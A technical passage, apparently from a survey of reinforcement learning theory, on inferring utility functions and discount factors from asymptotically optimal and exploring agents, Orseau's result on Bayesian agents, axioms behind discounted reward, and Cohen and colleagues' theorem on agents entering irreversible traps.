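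Write u(x) for the reward of observation x. Consider bandits in which one lever, the gamble, shows x with probability p and y otherwise, while the other lever always shows z. Amin and Singh use choices like this for agents that are optimal from the start. For an agent with geometric discounting that is only asymptotically optimal, the following argument uses just the definitions:

1. The gamble has an expected reward of pu(x) + (1−p)u(y). If this is higher than u(z), even a weakly optimal agent must pull the gamble on a share of steps that approaches one, as with the good lever in the earlier bandit. If the expected reward is lower than u(z), the same is true of the sure lever.
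2. Suppose that u(x) is higher than u(y), and u(z) lies between them. As p rises from 0 to 1, the gamble's expected reward rises steadily from u(y) to u(x). It equals u(z) at exactly one point, p* = (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)).
3. The agent favours the sure lever when p is below p* and the gamble when p is above it. At p* it may do anything, but its choices on either side locate p*.
4. If there are finitely many observations, let x be the best and y the worst, and set u(x) = 1 and u(y) = 0. Then u(z) = p* for every z, so nothing is left open except the zero and the unit.

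For example, if the agent switches at p = 0.3, then the value of z lies 30% of the way from y to x. If y is worth 0 and x is worth 1, z is worth 0.3. If y is worth 20 and x is worth 120, z is worth 50. A reward function that put z halfway between them would not fit the agent's behaviour. At p = 0.4, the agent pulls the gamble almost all the time, and by that reward function, on the 0-to-1 scale, each pull would earn 0.1 less on average than choosing z, forever.

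The observer still has to find the best and worst observations, and ties make this harder. If the agent settles on a lever that always shows x over one that always shows y, x and y may still be equally good. To check, the observer can add a small chance of a third observation, w, first to one lever and then to the other. If x is better than y, the agent favours the x lever both times, provided the chance is small enough. If x and y are equally good, the agent favours the lever with w when w is better than they are and avoids it when w is worse. Some w will reveal the tie unless all observations are equally good, in which case the reward is constant and any behaviour fits.

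So if a policy is asymptotically optimal in all these bandits for two non-constant reward functions of the latest observation, the two functions differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Amin and Singh prove the corresponding result for optimal agents. Their observer needs few environments, because each environment can test many states at once and halve the remaining range of possible rewards for each state. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, it needs about 30 environments.

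Such an observer can design any environment. Amin and Singh ran a more realistic test in which the observer could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some cell's reward by more than 5, so they had the observer choose a series of mazes. Asymptotically optimal agents are harder still to observe, because no finite record can establish that an agent has settled on a lever for good. The derivation therefore shows what the agent's whole policy determines about its utility function, and an observer could learn less than that by watching the agent.

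### Sooner and later rewards

In the limit, behaviour in these bandits does not depend on the discount factor γ, because the lever with the higher expected reward is best for every γ. But γ does affect repeated choices between sooner and later rewards. Suppose x is worth 1, y is worth 0, and the agent repeats the two-step cycle. The early plan shows x with probability p and otherwise y at the first step, then y at the second. The late plan shows y and then x. At the start of a cycle, the early plan is worth p and the late plan is worth γ.

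The agent therefore switches plans at p = γ. If it favours the late plan for p below 0.9 and the early plan above that, its discount factor is 0.9. At p = 0.95, always choosing the late plan would leave a gap of about 0.026 at the start of every cycle, so an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do this.

Amin and Singh describe a similar choice in a maze, where an agent prefers cell y to cell x, which has a higher reward, if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. If the agent stays in the cell it reaches and no other cell gives a reward, the reward of y must be at least γ⁷ times that of x, or about 21% of it when γ = 0.8. An observer who knew the rewards could use the same choice to find an upper bound on γ.

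If the agent's horizon grows, short delays no longer identify the discount sequence. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)) or 1/k³, the ratio of each weight to the previous one approaches one, so the agent ends up favouring the late plan for every p below 1. To tell these two sequences apart, the observer needs delays that grow with the agent's age. Suppose that at steps t = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, the agent chooses between two plans. The first gives an expected reward of p at each step until 2t, then nothing until 4t. The second gives nothing until 2t, then 1 at each step until 4t. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the two periods have 1/2 and 1/4 of the remaining weight, so the agent prefers the first plan when p is above 1/2. With 1/k³, they have about 3/4 and 3/16, so it prefers the first plan when p is above about 1/4.

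### What no environment reveals

These tests assume that an observation has the same reward whenever it occurs. If the reward can vary with time, behaviour in the limit cannot reveal any change that shrinks to zero, because such a change never affects which policies are asymptotically optimal. Suppose z is worth 0.3 + 1/t at step t instead of 0.3. In a bandit with p = 0.31, the sure lever is better before step 100 and the gamble is better after it. The agent's switching point in the limit is still 0.3, and no choice of x, y and p reveals the extra 1/t.

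Under geometric discounting, even the scale of the rewards can drift. For example, we can multiply every reward at step t by 0.75 + 0.25 sin(ln t), a factor that moves between 1/2 and 1 more and more slowly. Over any fixed number of steps, this factor eventually hardly changes, so at late steps it merely rescales the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value. The rescaled gap therefore goes to zero exactly when the original one does, in every environment. But the original and rescaled reward functions always differ in how much a reward at one late step is worth compared with a reward at a much later one.

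Potential shaping also preserves the asymptotically optimal policies in every environment if rewards can depend on the last two observations. Under geometric discounting, it changes the utility function only by a constant, as before. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), exact cancellation would require replacing γ with k/(k+2) at step k. Adding Φ(new observation) − Φ(old observation) instead differs from this by 2/(k+2) times Φ(new observation). This difference goes to zero, so the same policies remain asymptotically optimal, although the utilities of whole histories change by more than a constant.

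Behaviour in the limit gives no information about the early steps, which matter most to the utility function. With γ = 0.9, the first 100 steps carry almost all of the weight when utility is evaluated from step 1, but their rewards could be anything. An observer can infer early rewards from late behaviour only by assuming that the same rule applied throughout.

### What exploration adds

In a single bandit, the agent's final choice shows which lever is best but not how much worse the others are. A learner's path to that choice can reveal more, because many learners try a slightly worse lever more often than a much worse one. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies how to infer rewards from this exploration, a task it calls the inverse bandit problem. The observer sees which lever the learner pulls at each step but not the rewards. Since adding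 a constant to all rewards would not change the learner's behaviour, the observer is told the best lever's expected reward, but not which lever it is.

One type of learner always pulls the lever with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. In the standard version, the allowance is √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of steps and n is the number of times the learner has pulled the lever. When the learner switches between two levers, the levers' bounds must be almost equal. The difference between their average rewards is then almost the same size as the difference between their allowances, which the observer can calculate from the numbers of pulls.

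Suppose there are 10,000 steps, and at the last switches the learner has pulled the best lever about 9,500 times, a second lever 400 times and a third 100 times. The allowances are about 0.044, 0.215 and 0.429, and their differences imply that the second lever is about 0.17 worse than the best and the third about 0.39 worse. If the levers always show x, z and y respectively, z is about 56% of the way from y to x. We can thus find this ratio from a single learning process, but finding it from final behaviour requires a series of environments.

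Guo and colleagues prove a limit on the accuracy of any such inference. For every learner and nearly every bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 (all expected rewards must lie between 1/4 and 3/4), there is a second bandit such that any method's expected error about a worse lever is, in at least one of the two, at least

1/16 × 1/√(expected number of pulls of that lever)

or 1/16 if the lever gets less than one pull on average. The reason is that even an observer who saw the rewards could do no better than learn from that many noisy samples. For learners that use upper confidence bounds, and for others that drop a lever once it has clearly fallen behind, Guo and colleagues give methods that match this limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

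More exploration therefore makes the rewards easier to infer but increases the learner's regret. With two levers, the error in the inferred rewards is roughly proportional to 1/√regret, so halving it takes four times the regret. The best learners pull a worse lever only about ln T times in T steps, up to a factor that depends on how much worse it is. For them, halving the error means quadrupling ln T, for example by going from 10,000 steps to 10¹⁶. The error still goes to zero because, as Dann and colleagues argued, even these learners can never stop trying the worse lever.

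In simulations with two levers, Guo and colleagues found that the squared error fell almost in proportion to the regret. They also tested the method on battery charging, using real and simulated data. Each charging protocol was a lever, and its reward was the battery's expected lifetime. They could estimate the lifetimes from the order in which a learner tried 20 protocols, and the estimates improved as the record of its choices grew longer.

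The method relies on the observer knowing the learning algorithm. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of a learner that pulls levers at random for about T^(2/3) steps and then stays with the one that did best. Its regret grows more slowly than T, but an observer can learn from its pulls only which lever it chose at the end. The agent that pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is just as uninformative, because it follows the same schedule however bad that lever is. An observer who knows the type of algorithm but not the constant in its allowance can still recover the differences up to a common scale, and so can tell, for example, that one lever falls short of the best by twice as much as another.

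Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, relax this assumption and try to recover the learner's current beliefs about the levers instead of the levers' true rewards. They consider learners that randomise their choices, such as Thompson sampling. In their reference model, the probability of pulling a lever depends on how far its estimated reward is above or below a common threshold, divided by the learner's uncertainty about that lever. An observer who knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the amount of noise can calculate the current uncertainty from the number of pulls. If the observer also knows the probability of pulling each lever, they can calculate the exact differences between the estimated rewards.

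For example, suppose a learner pulls one lever with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3. If the model uses the normal distribution, the first estimate is 1.28 × 0.1 above the threshold and the second is 1.28 × 0.3 below it, so the learner's estimate for the first lever is about 0.51 higher. For learners that only approximately follow the reference model, Petriconi and colleagues bound the error by how far the learners' probabilities and estimates deviate from it.

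This inference becomes unreliable as the learner settles on one lever. Overestimating the probability of a lever by 0.01 shifts the lever's estimate by only 0.06 times the uncertainty if the true probability is 0.10, but by 0.8 times the uncertainty if it is 0.001. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only steps where the learner pulls a lever other than its usual one and both levers have a reasonably high probability. In simulations with four levers, the share of such steps approached zero as the learners converged.

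The learner's choice probabilities are hard to estimate because each step shows only one choice. One solution is to watch a learner that updates its beliefs only after a batch of pulls, so that the probabilities stay constant within the batch and the observer can estimate them from frequencies. Larger batches give better estimates but slow the learning. The values the observer recovers may also differ from the levers' true rewards. If a learner abandons a good lever after a run of bad luck, the observer recovers the low estimate that made the learner abandon it.

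## Whether a learning agent maximises one utility function before it converges

For any deterministic policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent's actions match the policy and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy then gets the maximum utility of 1 with certainty in every environment. Every deterministic agent therefore maximises some utility function from its first step, even an agent that presses red only on prime-numbered steps. The claim is trivially true, because no behaviour could refute it.

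This utility function is not continuous at infinity, since a history that departs from the policy only at step 1,000,000 has utility 0. A continuous version gives a reward of 1 for each step at which the agent follows the policy and weights the steps by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This is an ordinary discounted sum, so requiring continuity or discounting does not rule out the trick.

The expected utility of a random policy is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can't exceed the best of them. An agent that pulls the bad lever with probability 1/t at step t therefore maximises a utility function only if both levers are equally good under that function from step 2 on. Any other probabilities from step 2 on would then do just as well, so no utility function makes this agent's probabilities the only optimal ones.

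### What gives the claim content

One restriction is that utility can depend only on what the agent observes, not on what it does. Suppose an agent always pulls the left of two levers, whatever they show. Under this restriction, a utility function fits the agent in all environments only if it assigns every observation the same utility. If we also exclude constant functions, the agent does not maximise any single utility function across all environments.

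Requiring utility to be a sum of rewards restricts it only if the rewards are also limited in what they can depend on, for example, only the latest observation. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can define each step's reward as the change in utility at that step. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them may require a complete memory of the past.

A further restriction is to require the utility function to be simple. A program that computes the trivial utility function has to contain the policy, so it is about as long as the policy's own program. "Maximise the payments" is much shorter than a full list of what a learner does after every history, and it also covers environments that nobody considered when describing the learner.

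A learner doesn't know its environment, so these restrictions also have to cover its beliefs. A commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* notes that when an agent maximises a sum of prior times utility, the split between prior and utility function is ambiguous. Doubling the prior weight of one possibility and halving its utility leaves the product unchanged. The ambiguity remains even if the rewards are fixed. In the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one reply is that almost all policies are Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, which gives every computable environment a positive probability.

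*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result that AIXI, given a suitably bad universal prior, always follows a chosen policy, even a suboptimal one, provided the policy's value is not too small. For example, suppose the chosen policy earns 1/2 per step, and the prior gives probability 0.6 to environments in which any departure from it leads to zero reward forever. Departing is then worth at most 0.4 per step, so the agent never departs and never sees evidence against its belief. Saying that this agent maximises its expected reward therefore tells us little unless something other than its behaviour fixes the prior.

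### Orseau's result

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. Lattimore and Hutter say the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring against collecting reward in a principled way.

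The problem also appears in a much smaller class of environments, and the argument follows from the definitions. One lever always gives a reward of 1/2. A second lever gives 0 at first and may switch permanently to 1 at some step k. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second lever never switching, 1/4 to k = 1, 1/8 to k = 2 and so on, and discounts with γ = 0.9.

1. Suppose the agent has last tried the second lever at step s, and it gave 0. The probability that the lever switches at some point after s is then 1/(2ˢ + 1). Pulling the first lever gives no information about this, so the probability stays the same until the next try.
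2. Call this probability p. Trying the second lever again is worth at most 1 if the lever ever switches, and at most 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 if it never does. Staying with the first lever is worth 1/2.
3. A new try can therefore pay only if p + 0.45(1 − p) is at least 1/2, which requires p to be at least 1/11.
4. For s = 4, p is 1/17. Once the agent has seen the lever give 0 at step 4 or later, it never tries it again.

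If the lever switches after the last try, the agent never finds out, and its gap is 1/2 at every step from then on, so it is not even weakly optimal. A different prior would only change when the last try happens, because the probabilities of all the possible switch times must have a finite sum, so the total probability of the switches still to come eventually falls below any fixed positive threshold. An agent that tries the lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps using it once it finds that the lever has switched, is weakly optimal in all these environments.

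This small example depends on the fixed horizon. Under the weights 1/(k(k+1)), a try at step t gives up only 1/(t+1) of the remaining weight, so another try eventually becomes worthwhile even if p is tiny. If the last try was at step 10, the next becomes worthwhile at about step 1,000. The agent therefore keeps trying at very long intervals and converges in this class. Orseau's theorem concerns the class of all computable environments, which includes much harder cases.

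The failure comes from a lack of evidence about actions the agent never takes, not from bad predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that a predictor with a universal prior, watching any infinite computable sequence, makes at most about 1.4 errors per bit of the shortest program that generates the sequence. A poor prior delays correct prediction but does not prevent it. An agent can use such a predictor to learn the value of its own policy. In the example, the Bayesian agent correctly predicts every payment it receives but forgoes the other lever, which would pay twice as much.

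In the class of all computable environments, an agent that converges to optimality for a reward function, even weakly, does not maximise the expected discounted sum of those rewards under a fixed prior. This is compatible with the reply about "almost all policies", but the weakly optimal policies for this class must be among the exceptions. In a smaller class, an agent may both converge to optimality and maximise that sum. For example, if the second lever gives either 0 or 1 from the start, and the Bayesian agent assigns a probability above 1/11 to its giving 1, the agent tries the lever at once and is optimal from step 2 on.

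The result does not make the Bayesian agent irrational. The abstract of Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), describes AIXI's behaviour as sometimes suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one". By the agent's own probabilities, another try loses more than it is likely to gain. Asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment in the class, however improbable the agent considers it, and an agent that weighs environments by their probability has no reason to accept that requirement.

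### Exploration as a taste for information

One could try to attribute a single utility function to the converging agent by saying that the agent also values information, but less and less over time. A utility function over histories can include a bonus for information, because how much an observation shifts the agent's beliefs depends only on the prior and the history.

One can write down a suitable utility function for the agent that tries the second lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The rewards equal the payments, except that the agent gets a reward of 0.6 when it pulls the second lever at one of those steps and the lever pays nothing. A Bayesian agent with these rewards pulls the second lever at each of those steps, because 0.6 is more than 1/2, so it finds the switch if there is one. The average change in reward tends to zero over time, so under geometric discounting the new rewards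 are asymptotically equivalent to the payments in the weak sense. This agent maximises one utility function under a fixed prior from its first step, and it is weakly optimal for the payments in all these environments. Orseau's theorem does not rule this out, because the agent maximises something other than the payments.

But is 0.6 at powers of two a taste for information? A taste should have a price, meaning an amount of reward that the agent will give up for a given amount of information. Measure information in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss is one bit. With the probabilities above, and no tries except at powers of two, each try costs about 1/2 in lost payments and yields the following:

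| Step of the try | Expected information | Reward given up per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.037 bits | 14 |
| 32 | 0.00027 bits | 1,900 |
| 64 | 0.000000008 bits | 64 million |

So the agent's preference for information doesn't fade. The agent explores less often, but the reward it gives up per bit of information grows without limit. At step 31 it also passes up almost exactly the information that it explores to get at step 32, even though it would give up the same reward for it at either step. The bonus for information therefore comes only from the exploration schedule, which makes it the trivial utility function again, applied only to the steps on which the agent explores.

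The agents with general guarantees come closer to having a preference for information, but none of them trades information against reward at a fixed rate either. BayesExp explores according to a simple rule, a falling threshold, which also determines its behaviour in environments nobody has tested. But it ignores reward while it explores. Offered a plan with 1 bit and no reward, or one with 0.99 bits and a reward of 1, it takes the first, although an agent that valued a bit at less than 100 units of reward would take the second. BayesExp is more accurately described as alternating between two utility functions. Inq decides at random whether to explore. An agent with a fixed rate would always explore when the information was worth more than the reward it gave up, never explore when it was worth less, and randomise only when the two were equal.

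The description "it values information" is therefore substantive but false of these agents if the value they place on information must stay fixed. If that value may vary freely with the step, the description is true but only restates what they do. A falling threshold is somewhere in between, because it is at least much shorter than the behaviour it describes.

### The axioms behind discounted reward

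Instead of searching for a utility function that fits a learner, one can ask which conditions on preferences guarantee that discounted rewards represent them. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives seven. The objects of preference are pairs of a starting state and a policy, and the preferences must not depend on the time or on the earlier history. Four of the axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The other three concern time:

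- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies lead to exactly the same process from a state, the agent is indifferent between them.
- Dynamic consistency: if the agent prefers one plan for the steps after its next action, it still prefers that plan once it has taken the action and before it sees the result.
- Horizon continuity: the utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of following the first policy forever.

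From these axioms Pitis derives a recursive formula:

utility = reward + Γ × expected utility from the next state

Here the reward and the discount factor Γ (distinct from the remaining weight Γₜ) both depend on the current state and action. The axioms allow Γ to vary between states and actions. It can even exceed 1 in places, provided there is enough discounting in the long run.

Pitis's cliff example describes preferences that look reasonable but that no fixed discount factor can represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can never climb. Staying forever on the high path has utility 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. From the middle path, jumping down immediately has utility 80, and jumping one step later has utility 70. From the high path, two immediate jumps have utility 70, and taking one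 more step on the high path before the two jumps has utility 60.

With a fixed discount factor γ, a step along the middle path must have reward 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so for any γ, staying in the middle forever would have a higher utility than staying high forever, when it should be 50 lower. For γ = 0.9, the utilities are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path. Pitis's formula fits all the numbers if a step on the high path has reward 25 and Γ = 0.5, and a step on the middle path has reward 0 and Γ = 0.875.

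The mismatch affects only policies that are not optimal. Pitis proves that if an optimal policy exists, then for every fixed γ below one, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal and gives the right utility to each action followed by optimal behaviour. An agent that has converged therefore looks like a maximiser of ordinary discounted reward, whatever its Γ. The difference shows in how one ranks mistakes, which a learner makes until it converges. Pitis shares this concern because an agent may never find the optimal policy.

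Bowling and colleagues use their similar theorem to settle Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They add a condition to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. For any step t and possible futures A and B, the agent's preference for "t then A" over "t then B" must be γ(t) times as strong as its preference for A over B, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Preferences between lotteries are enough to define "times as strong". If γ(t) = 1, for example, the agent must be indifferent between a fair coin toss that gives "t then A" or B and one that gives "t then B" or A.

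The reward hypothesis holds for rewards that depend only on the latest step if and only if preferences meet all five conditions. An agent that wants to press different colours on its first two steps violates the fifth. It prefers blue after red and red after blue, so the earlier press reverses its preference between two futures. No reward that depends only on the latest press can express this, though a reward that also depends on the previous press can.

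### Which axiom a converging learner breaks

Suppose the agent that tries the second lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on otherwise maximises expected payments. At step 15, it calculates that trying the lever at step 16 would lose it about 0.43 in discounted reward. At step 16 it tries the lever anyway, although it has learned nothing relevant in between. If we read its calculations and choices as preferences, it violates dynamic consistency. An agent using Thompson sampling does the same when it draws a new environment and changes its plan without new evidence.

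The violation disappears if the state includes the step number and the rewards include the bonus of 0.6. Pitis describes a general version of this construction, which adds to the state any part of the history that affects the agent's preferences. But a state that includes the step number occurs only once, so its rewards can be chosen to fit whatever the agent does there. The axiom then holds for the same reason that every agent maximises the trivial utility function.

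Whether the learner still breaks the axiom in the limit depends on the kind of convergence. Under geometric discounting, the weakly optimal agent breaks it at every power of two. These violations become less frequent, but each late one still causes a loss of about 0.45, measured from the step before. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the normalised loss from each violation also falls to zero. Inq's probability of exploring goes to zero, so its expected loss does too, but it may still explore infinitely often. Only an agent that stops exploring altogether satisfies the axiom from some step on.

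Strong asymptotic optimality conflicts with these frameworks in another way. If we draw all of Inq's random numbers in advance, the resulting version is no longer strongly optimal. Before the draw, however, every history is as likely under this version as under Inq, so anyone who ranks policies by the probabilities they give to histories must be indifferent between the two. Whether an agent is strongly optimal therefore can't depend only on its expected utility over histories.

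Bowling and colleagues would deny that the learner's goals violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They discuss the evidence that people's choices violate these axioms, and reply that having a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. A designer can likewise say that the rewards of the agent with the two levers satisfy all the axioms from the first step, and that the agent pursues them imperfectly. This seems right for the designer, but an observer who sees only the behaviour has to decide which parts of it count as mistakes.

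### From utility to reward and back

*Utility versus Reward function* examines when a reward function can replace an agent's utility function. If the agent knows it will act for a fixed number of steps, either kind of function can replace the other. With an infinite future, every bounded discounted reward function corresponds to a bounded utility function, but a bounded utility function may not correspond to any bounded discounted reward function.

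One can turn a utility function into rewards by choosing a default policy and calculating, after each step, the expected utility if the agent followed that policy from then on. The reward for a step is the change in this expected utility, divided by the step's discount weight. The discounted rewards of the first n steps add up to the expected utility after step n minus the expected utility at the start. If the utility function is continuous at infinity, this total approaches the utility of the whole history minus a constant, so the same policies are optimal for the rewards as for the utility function.

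Without continuity, the rewards from this construction can lose all information about the utility function. Let utility be 1 if the agent presses red at every step and 0 otherwise, which is the trivial utility function for the policy "always press red". Let the default be to press blue. The expected utility under the default is then 0 after every history, so every reward is 0, although always pressing red has utility 1. If the default is to press red instead, the construction works, but with γ = 0.9 the reward for a first blue press at step 100 is about −38,000.

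Rewards can also grow without bound when the utility function is continuous. Suppose each red press at step k adds 1/(k(k+1)) to the utility. With discount weights of 0.9ᵏ, the reward for a red press must be about 3.7 at step 100 and 35,000 at step 200. Asymptotic optimality assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so it may not apply to a reward function that is equivalent to a utility function.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent calculates every expected value exactly. *Utility versus Reward function* therefore limits the equivalence to logically omniscient agents. Two learners that estimate these values imperfectly may behave differently if one is given the utility function and the other is given the equivalent rewards.

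### Universal agents with general utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter give AIXI a utility function directly rather than through rewards. They require the function to be continuous at infinity, which ensures that an optimal policy exists. Their class of agents includes Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which explore because they value surprise for its own sake, so an agent's utility function can consist entirely of a preference for information.

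The extension reveals a choice that was hidden when utility came from reward functions. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing predictions after finitely many steps, and no algorithm can filter all of them out. If the end of the predictions is treated as the agent's death, the utility function must also cover finite histories. It can instead be treated as complete ignorance about what comes next, in which case Wyeth and Hutter evaluate the future by its worst possible continuation.

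The two readings can favour different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction each time and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better. If the end means ignorance and the smallest possible reward is 1, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives 1 per step, so action 2 is better. The rewards and probabilities are the same in both cases, so they do not determine a single utility function even for an agent that maximises expected utility from the start. The two readings agree if the smallest possible reward is 0.

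Wyeth and Hutter say that convergence guarantees are hard to prove in this setting. Even stating one requires a new definition, because there may be no discount weights by which to divide the gap in expected utility. If the gap is not divided by anything, continuity makes it go to zero for every policy, as it did for discounted sums. A natural replacement for the weights would be the difference between the highest and lowest utilities still possible after the history so far. For discounted sums, this difference is the remaining weight Γₜ if every reward between 0 and 1 remains possible, so the new definition agrees with the old one. But the ratio is undefined once all remaining histories have the same utility, because the difference is then zero.

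## Irreversible events and agents with no choices left

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position, so an irreversible mistake soon stops counting against it. Suppose an agent can stay or leave at every step. Staying gives a reward of 0.9. Leaving gives 0, after which the agent sees a blank screen and gets 0 forever, whatever it does. An agent that leaves at step 50 has a normalised value of 0 at that step, while the best policy has a value of 0.9. From step 51 on, the best possible value is also 0, so the gap is zero. Leike and colleagues describe all actions in a trap as "equally bad and thus optimal". This agent and one that always stays are therefore both strongly asymptotically optimal in this environment, although after a million steps the first has collected about 900,000 less reward.

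Behind the blank screen, the agent is also optimal for every reward function that depends only on observations, because its actions no longer affect what it observes. All its remaining actions are equally good whether the blank screen is worth 0 or 1, so an observer can't learn from them which value the agent believes or wants it to have. A reward function that depends on the actions themselves could still rank them. The decision to leave is informative only if the agent knew what leaving would do. An agent that valued the blank screen would leave on purpose, but one that valued the 0.9 might leave to find out what happens.

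A trapped agent does incur regret, because regret compares it with the best policy from the first step. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. She also shows that no agent can always avoid traps without help. Suppose that in one environment action a gives a reward of 1 at every step and action b leads to 0 forever, and that in a second environment the two actions are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in before it first acts, so in at least one of them it enters the trap with probability 1/2 or more. Yet an agent that always takes action a is strongly asymptotically optimal in both, since it is optimal from the start in the first and trapped from step 2 in the second.

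### Why a learning agent enters the trap

Asymptotic optimality allows an agent to enter a trap, and even requires it to if the agent must be strongly optimal in all computable environments. The reason is the same as in Lattimore and Hutter's up/down proof. In a changed environment where leaving leads to a reward of 1 forever, an agent that never leaves would stay about 0.1 short of optimal and never find out. A strongly optimal agent must therefore leave eventually, with probability 1, in both environments. In the original environment, it gives up 0.9 at every later step to rule out a possible loss of 0.1 per step.

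An agent that explores less and less can still leave eventually with probability 1. If it leaves with probability 1/(100 + t) at step t and γ = 0.9, its gap before leaving is at most 9/(100 + t), which goes to zero. But the probability that it has not left after n steps is 100/(100 + n), which is 50% after 100 steps and 1% after 9,900.

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent leaves at some step. The event is accessible infinitely often if there are

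- a kind of situation that a program can recognise and that recurs forever,
- a computable plan,
- a fixed number of steps k, and
- a fixed positive probability ε,

such that following the plan for k steps from any of these situations would make the event happen with probability above ε. An event that is not accessible infinitely often "becomes inaccessible".

The theorem relies on the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's normalised value in the true environment does not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The agent is therefore either destroyed or eventually unable to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case "incapacitated", because an advanced agent that cannot destroy itself would have lost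 access to much else.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any recurring situation and any plan that lasts one step. Suppose the agent follows the plan in that situation only a finite number of times, say four. In a changed environment, the fifth time leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never finds out, so each time the situation recurs, its value is below the best by more than some fixed amount. This contradicts strong optimality, so it must follow the plan infinitely often.
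2. For a plan of m steps, assume that the agent completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often. If it completed the whole plan only finitely often, it would stand infinitely often just one step away from a reward of 1 forever in some changed environment, and the same contradiction would follow. So the agent tries every computable plan, of every length, infinitely often.
3. If an event is accessible infinitely often, each complete attempt at the corresponding plan has a probability above ε of making it happen. With ε = 0.01, the event has at most a 37% chance of not having happened after 100 separate attempts, and about 0.004% after 1,000. Over infinitely many attempts, the event happens with probability 1.

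The theorem allows for agents that never run out of choices. For example, an agent with a red and a blue button will eventually have pressed both, and can still choose between them. Events such as "the agent presses red infinitely often" count as inaccessible from the start, because no finite number of steps can settle them. The theorem applies only to events that a finite plan can bring about, and is alarming when such an event is irreversible.

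For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result. Either the event happens, or the steps at which it is accessible no longer make up a positive share of all steps. A weakly optimal agent could therefore avoid a trap that is open only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but not the blank screen, since the agent can leave at any step.

### How much the theorem depends on its assumptions

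If staying gave a reward of 1, the agent could stay forever and still be optimal in every environment that looks the same until it leaves, because no reward is higher than 1. But the theorem applies even if the reward is 0.999, since an agent that permanently falls 0.001 short of optimal is not asymptotically optimal. According to Cohen and colleagues, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything even when the No Heaven Assumption is false. So the theorem needs the assumption, but even if it were false, that would do little to protect the agents people have designed.

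The requirement to succeed in all computable environments matters more. The proof relies on the changed environments, in which some plan leads to a reward of 1 forever after a certain number of attempts. If the class of environments contains only the original stay-or-leave environment, always staying is optimal. One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might always be missing out. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI can also decide never to try something it thinks unlikely to work, and the paper calls this reasonable given the theorem. For someone who accepts that judgement, the theorem is mainly a reason not to aim for asymptotic optimality in all computable environments.

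The theorem also doesn't limit how long an agent can wait before it starts exploring. Suppose an agent stays for its first billion steps and then starts to run Inq. Whatever has happened by then, the environment it faces is still computable, and geometric discounting works the same way at every time step, so the agent is still strongly asymptotically optimal. A designer can therefore postpone the danger for as long as they like, but the agent learns nothing about leaving in the meantime.

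### Assuming that mistakes can be repaired

Many results avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover. Leike and colleagues compare two agents at step t. One has followed the optimal policy until then, and the other has followed the worst policy but can now switch. An environment is recoverable if the difference between the best values available to them, on average, goes to zero as t grows. The stay-or-leave environment is not recoverable, because this difference is always 0.9.

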